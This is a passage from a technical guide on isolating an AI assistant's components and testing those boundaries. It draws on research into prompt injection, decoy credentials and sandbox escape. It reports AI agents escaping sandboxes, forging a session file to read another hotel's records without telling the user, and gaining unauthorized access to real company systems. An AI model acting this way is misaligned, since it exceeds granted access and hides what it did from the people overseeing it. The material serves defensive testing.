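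| Payee | Saved payee 7, Harlow Print (from the programmer's request) | Account 20417735 (from an email) |
| Amount | $480 (from an email) | $480 (from an email) |
| Invoice number | 2093 (from an email) | 2094 (from an email) |
| Decision | Pay the account in the saved record | Refuse, because the payee must be a saved record that the programmer chose |

The policy lets the tool take the amount from an email, because the programmer does not want to type in every figure, but the amount must be within the limit. The tool cannot take the payee from an email. It also rejects any invoice number it has already paid, so an attacker cannot make it pay the same invoice twice.

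The tool refuses the second request because of where the account number came from, which a check of the format alone would have missed.

Some attacks would still work. An email could inflate Harlow Print's invoice to $600, but the money would go to a supplier the programmer knows, and she could ask for it back. An attacker who took control of the orchestrator could invent the origins. But the payment tool itself stores the saved payees and their limits, so the attacker could pay only those suppliers, up to their limits.

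The most valuable target is now the list of payees. The programmer has to update Harlow Print's record if it really changes banks, and an attacker may try to persuade her with a convincing email that it has. No boundary between processes will prevent that. She should confirm the change by calling the supplier on a number she already has, and the payment tool should accept changes only through its own window, which the model cannot operate.

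### How often to ask the user

A simpler design would ask the programmer to approve every payment, message and code change. The main objection is that people who see many prompts stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate does not prove they are careless, because most requests are probably safe.

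A more informative test, run by Anthropic and described on the website Hyrax, used dangerous commands. People caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier caught 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline. Anthropic used this comparison to justify a change to its own product, but the decline in people's performance over a session is what one would expect if the objection is right.

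These figures weaken the case for IsolateGPT's dialogs. A single exchange between two apps can require the user's consent three times, and people who let most dangerous commands through may also let through requests that carry a warning. Session and permanent permissions reduce the number of dialogs, but they also give an attacker more time to act unchecked.

The classifier requires less of the user, but it missed about one dangerous command in nine. A sandbox blocks some actions outright, so the agent does not have to ask about them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance" because somebody has to configure each new ability.

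Data labels can also reduce approval requests, since the system can approve any action that complies with its policy and ask only about the rest. Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, built an agent, PRUDENTIA, that uses this approach. Unlike earlier systems of this kind, PRUDENTIA gives the planning model information about the policies, so the model can look for a way to do the task that needs no approval. The team compared it on AgentDojo with three other designs, all using GPT-5. One, FIDES, is an earlier system that hides untrusted data in variables much as CaMeL does.

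| Design | Tasks completed | Tasks completed without any approvals | Approvals across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before every consequential action | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Add data labels and policies | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| Also hide untrusted data (FIDES) | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Also plan around the policies (PRUDENTIA) | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

PRUDENTIA needed about one-seventh as many approvals as the first design and completed more tasks. The improvement depends on the model, since with the older GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA needed more approvals than FIDES and completed fewer tasks without approval. With GPT-4o, it also cost roughly four to ten times as much to run as the design that only added labels, though still only a few cents per task.

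PRUDENTIA avoids some approval requests by asking the user to trust a whole message. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten jobs, it can ask once whether to trust the email and then act on it freely, instead of asking the user to approve ten actions. This is convenient for a to-do list but dangerous for the false invoice. The programmer might well trust an email that appears to come from Harlow Print, and her one click would turn the attacker's account number into trusted data. The experiments could not reveal this problem because they assumed that a person would recognize and stop any harmful action.

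Asking the programmer about the payment is safer than asking about the email. The payment tool should write the question from its own records, because the model's description of the payment could be misleading. If the dialog shows that the account does not belong to any saved payee, the programmer has a specific reason to stop.

People may also pay more attention to a whole plan than to its individual steps. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of proposed plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Many of the plan rejections probably concern quality rather than safety. Still, a design like CaMeL could show the user its plan before any untrusted text has influenced it, and the user would have to read it only once.

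In the assistant, the programmer could let payments to saved suppliers go through without a prompt if they are within her limits. The payment tool would prompt her only for a new payee, a change of bank details or an unusually large amount. She might see these prompts a few times a month, so she would be more likely to read them.

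## Testing whether the isolation limits damage

The programmer's audit produced a list of what each part of the assistant should be able to reach. An inspection can easily miss something, but a test can show whether the list is right. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the agent OpenClaw in one of its sandboxes and initially blocked outside connections except to language models. It then told the agent to find out how and why it had been deployed. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred its operator's full name and reconstructed a timeline of the institute's research.

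### A test procedure

The tester assumes that an attacker already controls one component and measures what the attacker gains, so the tester does not have to estimate how often a model would follow a hidden instruction.

1. Make a copy of the assistant with a test mailbox, a throwaway repository and the payment service's test mode. Run the copy inside a second, stronger sandbox in case the first one fails.
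2. For each part, list the credentials it should be able to read and the ones it should be able to use.
3. Plant dummy credentials, with a different one in each place.
4. Replace one part with a script that has the same sandbox and entitlements. Have the script try to read every credential and call every other part. Then restore the original and move on to the next part.
5. Run ordinary tasks with all the real parts in place.
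6. Run hostile tasks, such as the false invoice and the malicious test in the client's code.
7. Record every crossing, meaning every time a part reads or uses something that is not on its list.
8. Switch off one boundary at a time and repeat the attempts it should have stopped.

The fourth step uses a script because a real model might refuse a harmful request, which would hide a missing boundary. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a sandbox by giving an agent 94 harmful commands to run in it. The sandbox blocked 57 commands, and its approval step stopped another 4. Five took effect, but only one clearly crossed the boundary. The other 28 are weak evidence about the sandbox: the agent itself refused 5, 10 could not run in the test setup, 11 ran without effect and 2 were inconclusive. Counting every harmless outcome as a success would therefore overstate the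 sandbox's protection.

The test should include ordinary tasks because a model may cross a boundary without any attacker. Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test in which models do routine jobs in deliberately weakened sandboxes with something useful just outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the test distinguishes between reaching outside, using what is there, and using it without reasonable authorization. The newest models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, used what was outside without reasonable authorization in only 0.6% to 1.6% of cases, compared with 25.8% for the older Mythos 5. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox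 Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 is less likely to escape sandboxes in controlled tests.

The programmer should record all three levels, since a model that reaches outside and then stops has still found a hole in the sandbox. Instructions that told the model what kind of sandbox it was in, and told it to stop and report when it lacked permission, reduced attempts to reach outside by 68% to 96%. She could add similar instructions to the assistant, but she should also run the test without them to see what the sandbox does by itself.

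A tester can take some hostile tasks from *SandboxBench*, an open test suite with 15 challenges. Eight involve escaping from containers, three involve getting data past network filters, and four involve finding planted credentials.

Tasks that involve a real model need several runs because its answers can vary. When Jing asked three models to judge the same commands five times, all five answers agreed in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Even 20 runs without a crossing are compatible with a true crossing rate of up to about 16%.

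### Where to plant dummy credentials

A decoy credential looks real but gives no access, and any attempt to use it raises an alarm. Ghifiardi (2026) found in *Optional Traps* that a decoy's location matters a great deal, using a mock service that held protected records. In the first experiment, the service leaked a real key, and the decoys were elsewhere. A small model ignored every decoy, took the real key and exported the records.

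The second experiment put a dummy key where the real one had been:

| Setup | Sessions in which the agent exported the records | Sessions in which the system cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Real key leaked | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak replaced with a dummy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The dummy key exposed the attacker, but only removing the real key prevented damage. The experiment used one small model and told it where to look, so a more capable attacker might recognize the trap. The programmer should still put dummies where real credentials used to be, such as in the old settings file and the test runner's environment.

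A tester can also put a dummy credential in the model's context. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a prototype in which the model's context contains dummy credentials while the software that runs the tools keeps the real ones. If the tester's dummy later appears in an email or a web request, she knows it leaked from the context.

An alarm can go off without an attack. In another of Ghifiardi's experiments, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used the dummy key it found instead, and the system cut it off. In a test, this shows that the agent will use credentials nobody gave it. The risk of cutting off a legitimate agent in normal use is a reason to choose a response that is easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute block in Ghifiardi's system.

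### Experiments that change only the isolation

The last step of the procedure shows whether a particular boundary caused the difference in results. Comparing different agents rarely shows this, because the agents differ in many other ways. Wu and colleagues came closer by comparing IsolateGPT with a similar system that had a shared context, and some experiments from 2026 change only one boundary.

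Jing tested an agent's protective software with and without the operating system's sandbox. Of 117 attempts to get around the software's rules, 30.8% succeeded without the sandbox and 7.7% with it. This test simulated the sandbox, so Jing also ran commands with the real one on and off. Among 88 valid pairs of runs, 45 commands ran only when the sandbox was off, and none ran only when it was on. Turning the sandbox off also removed the approval step, which may account for a little of the difference.

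The version with the sandbox refused 6 of 54 ordinary tasks. Jing attributes these refusals to the sandbox blocking the temporary folder, which the rules allowed the agent to use. The programmer could make the same mistake if she set her orchestrator's rules and her tools' sandboxes separately.

*The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a tool for retrieving hotel records, only one of which let the model choose the hotel. The users had access to several hotels but were working on only one. The first version took the hotel's number as an argument and checked that the user had access to that hotel. When a plausible business request led the agent to ask for another hotel's records, the tool returned them in all 26 cases. The second version had no such argument and got the hotel from a session file. It never accepted a call that named another hotel.

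In 12 of 56 trials, the agent got around the second version by using its command shell to change which hotel the session was for, and it never told the user. The session file was plain text, whereas the real product uses a signed token that an agent cannot forge. The assistant's record of which tools each context can call needs similar protection, because the repository tool could otherwise change it.

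Baig and colleagues suspected that access to a shell explained the leaks, so they ran one Claude model with and without a shell, 15 times each. It leaked nothing in either condition. A shell makes this kind of forgery possible, but models differ in whether they attempt it. A programmer who switches models may get one that does, so it is safer to remove the shell or protect the file.

A written rule against using other hotels' data also reduced the Claude models' leaks from 18 of 18 trials to 0 of 18, with the hotel argument still available. However, the rule works only if the model keeps obeying it, while removing the argument works whatever the model tries to request.

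### How a failed boundary shows in the logs

The log usually records a refusal when a boundary holds, but it records an ordinary success when the boundary fails, so the tester has to look for successes that should not have happened.

| Boundary in the assistant | Record if it holds | Record if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Keychain group of the payment tool | The mail tool gets an error when it requests the payment key | The mail tool gets the key |
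| Network block on the test runner | The connection fails | The tester's own server receives a request |
| Rule that payees must be saved records | The payment tool refuses an account number from an email | The payment service's test mode shows a payment to that account |
| Separation of the code and invoice contexts | A marker phrase planted in the code appears only in the code context | The phrase also appears in the invoice context |

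The tester should check a command's effect as well as the log. In Jing's test, the sandbox blocked deletions outside the agent's folder only if the files were on the same disk volume as the folder. When a command deleted a decoy file on another volume, the command reported success and no denial appeared anywhere, so the missing file was the only sign that the sandbox had failed.

Logs can also attribute calls to the wrong agent. Some agents in the hotel experiment used a session file from a neighboring trial, and the log recorded their calls under that trial's name. As a result, one Claude trial seemed to have followed an injected instruction, but another agent had caused the leak. The log should record both the credential presented with each call and the process that made the call, as identified by the operating system.

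It should also record the permissions in force at the time. Baig and colleagues first looked for calls that used an unfamiliar session file and found only 5 of the 12 forgeries. In the other 7, the agent had edited the file it already had.

Some records may be missing. When two processes wrote to Jing's log at once, it lost about 10% of their records, and with eight it lost 31%. Making the processes take turns fixed this, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The assistant's parts may all write to one log, so the programmer should number her test attempts and look for gaps in the numbers.

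Searching logs after a run is a poor substitute for checking the boundary beforehand. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, and the fourth case, from January 2026, was discovered only in August. Test software that tried to contact an outside address before each run could have revealed the mistake immediately.

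### Counting what each part can reach

The programmer can compare designs simply by counting how many credentials each part can reach. The following illustrative count uses the assistant's original five parts (the model, the orchestrator and the three tools) and three credentials, which make 15 possible pairs of a part and a credential. It leaves out the PDF reader and the test runner because neither should be able to read a credential or request its use.

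| Design | Read reach | Use reach |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one process | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Separate processes, with copies of all three credentials in the orchestrator | 6 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Separate processes, with each credential only in its own tool | 3 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| The same, with the model limited to mail for one task | 3 of 15 | 7 of 15 |

When all five parts share one process, an attacker who controls any of them can read all three credentials, which gives 5 × 3 = 15 pairs of compromised part and exposed credential. When each tool has its own process and credential, only three pairs remain. Giving the orchestrator copies of all three credentials adds three more.

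Use reach falls less, to nine pairs. Each tool can use its own credential, which makes three pairs, and the model and the orchestrator can each request all three actions, which adds six. If the orchestrator lets the model use only the mail tool for one task, the model's pairs drop from three to one and the total drops to seven.

The count of nine includes only direct requests. Pirch and colleagues point out that tools that share a model's context can influence one another through it. An attacker who controls the mail tool could return text that leads the model to request a payment. If the programmer counts this route and assumes the model will follow any text it reads, use reach with separate tools goes back up to 15. Limiting the model to mail still brings it down to seven, because the mail tool can then mislead the model only into using mail. The restriction therefore lowers use reach by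 eight, compared with two when only direct requests are counted.

### From pairs to possible losses

Counting pairs treats every pair as equally likely to be exploited and equally harmful. A design with a low count can still be dangerous if one of its pairs combines a part that attackers can easily control with a credential that lets them empty a bank account.

Suppose the programmer's business account contains $20,000, and she limits total payments to $1,000 a day. The table shows the most she could lose on the first day, leaving out her rule about saved payees.

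| Part the attacker controls | No limit | Limit in the payment tool | Limit at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model or orchestrator | $20,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Mail or repository tool, by misleading the model | $20,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Payment tool | $20,000 | $20,000 | $1,000 |

The limit does not change the number of pairs, but it cuts most of the possible losses by 95%. An attacker who controls the payment tool can ignore a limit inside it and use the key directly, so it is better to set the limit at the bank if the bank offers one. Somebody also has to watch the account, because she could lose $7,000 if she checked it only once a week.

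Likelihood can be included by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results:

expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …

p is the chance that an attacker gains control of a part during the year, and L is the resulting loss. Suppose the chance is 10% for the model, which reads strangers' mail every day, and 0.5% for the payment tool. Without a limit, the model contributes $2,000 to the expected loss and the payment tool $100. A limit in the payment tool reduces the model's contribution to $100, assuming she notices within a day. The two then contribute equally, although an attacker is 20 times less likely to control the payment tool.

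These probabilities are guesses, and she has no good way to measure them. She can still use the calculation to find out which guesses would change her decision. The calculation also leaves out losses that are hard to price, such as a client's stolen code or a mailbox that lets an attacker reset her other passwords.

### How often tools separate the worker from the orchestrator

*Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, June 2026) examined 12 popular open-source agents that test other systems' security. Each has an orchestrator, which needs the secret keys, and a worker, which runs commands. The researchers assumed an attacker controlled the system the agent was testing, and checked how far the attacker could get.

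| Finding | Number of tools |
|---|---|
| No operating-system sandbox around the worker | 3 of 12 |
| The attacker could reach secrets | 11 of 12 |
| The attacker could plant lasting changes in code or settings | 10 of 12 |
| The attacker could get out to the user's computer or its network | 10 of 12 |

Many of the tools ran the worker and the orchestrator in the same container, so an attacker who controlled the worker could also get the orchestrator's keys. Separate containers helped only if the two components shared little else. One tool separated them but gave both the same internal key and network. The attacker could still escape the sandbox in seven of the nine tools that had one.

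These tools are unusual because security testing requires extra network privileges, which weaken a container. The researchers also work for Cracken, which sells security-testing software. The rates may therefore be higher than for an assistant that handles mail and invoices. But the workers needed no secrets to do their jobs, so much of the exposure was avoidable.

The study also supports the assumption that an attacker will eventually control some part. When the researchers simulated ten of the tools with six leading models, they got their own code to run on the worker in 97.8% of attempts. Seven of the 12 tools had rules meant to limit the agent's actions, but the rules applied to the model's requests, not to what the worker did. An attacker on the worker could bypass all of these rules, and the user would notice only by reading the worker's raw system logs.

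### Failures that happen together

A test that compromises one part at a time can make a design look safer than it is, because several boundaries may depend on the same thing. If two sandboxes each have a 1% chance of failing in a year and fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.01%. If both also depend on one kernel that has a 0.1% chance of failing, that chance rises to about 0.11%, which is 11 times as high.

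Shared configuration can have the same effect. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. Container mistakes are also becoming easier to exploit, since AISI found that leading models can reliably exploit common ones, such as excessive privileges and outdated software. If the programmer copied one faulty sandbox profile to all her tools, finding the fault once could be enough to get past every tool's sandbox.

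The orchestrator is another shared point, because it can request all three actions even if every tool's sandbox holds.

The programmer can test shared layers such as the kernel by adding them to the list of parts. An attacker who controls the Mac's kernel could probably get the mailbox password and the repository token from the tools that use them. If the payment key is in the Secure Enclave, the attacker could use it but not copy it. The bank's limit of $1,000 a day would still apply, because the bank enforces it on its own computers.
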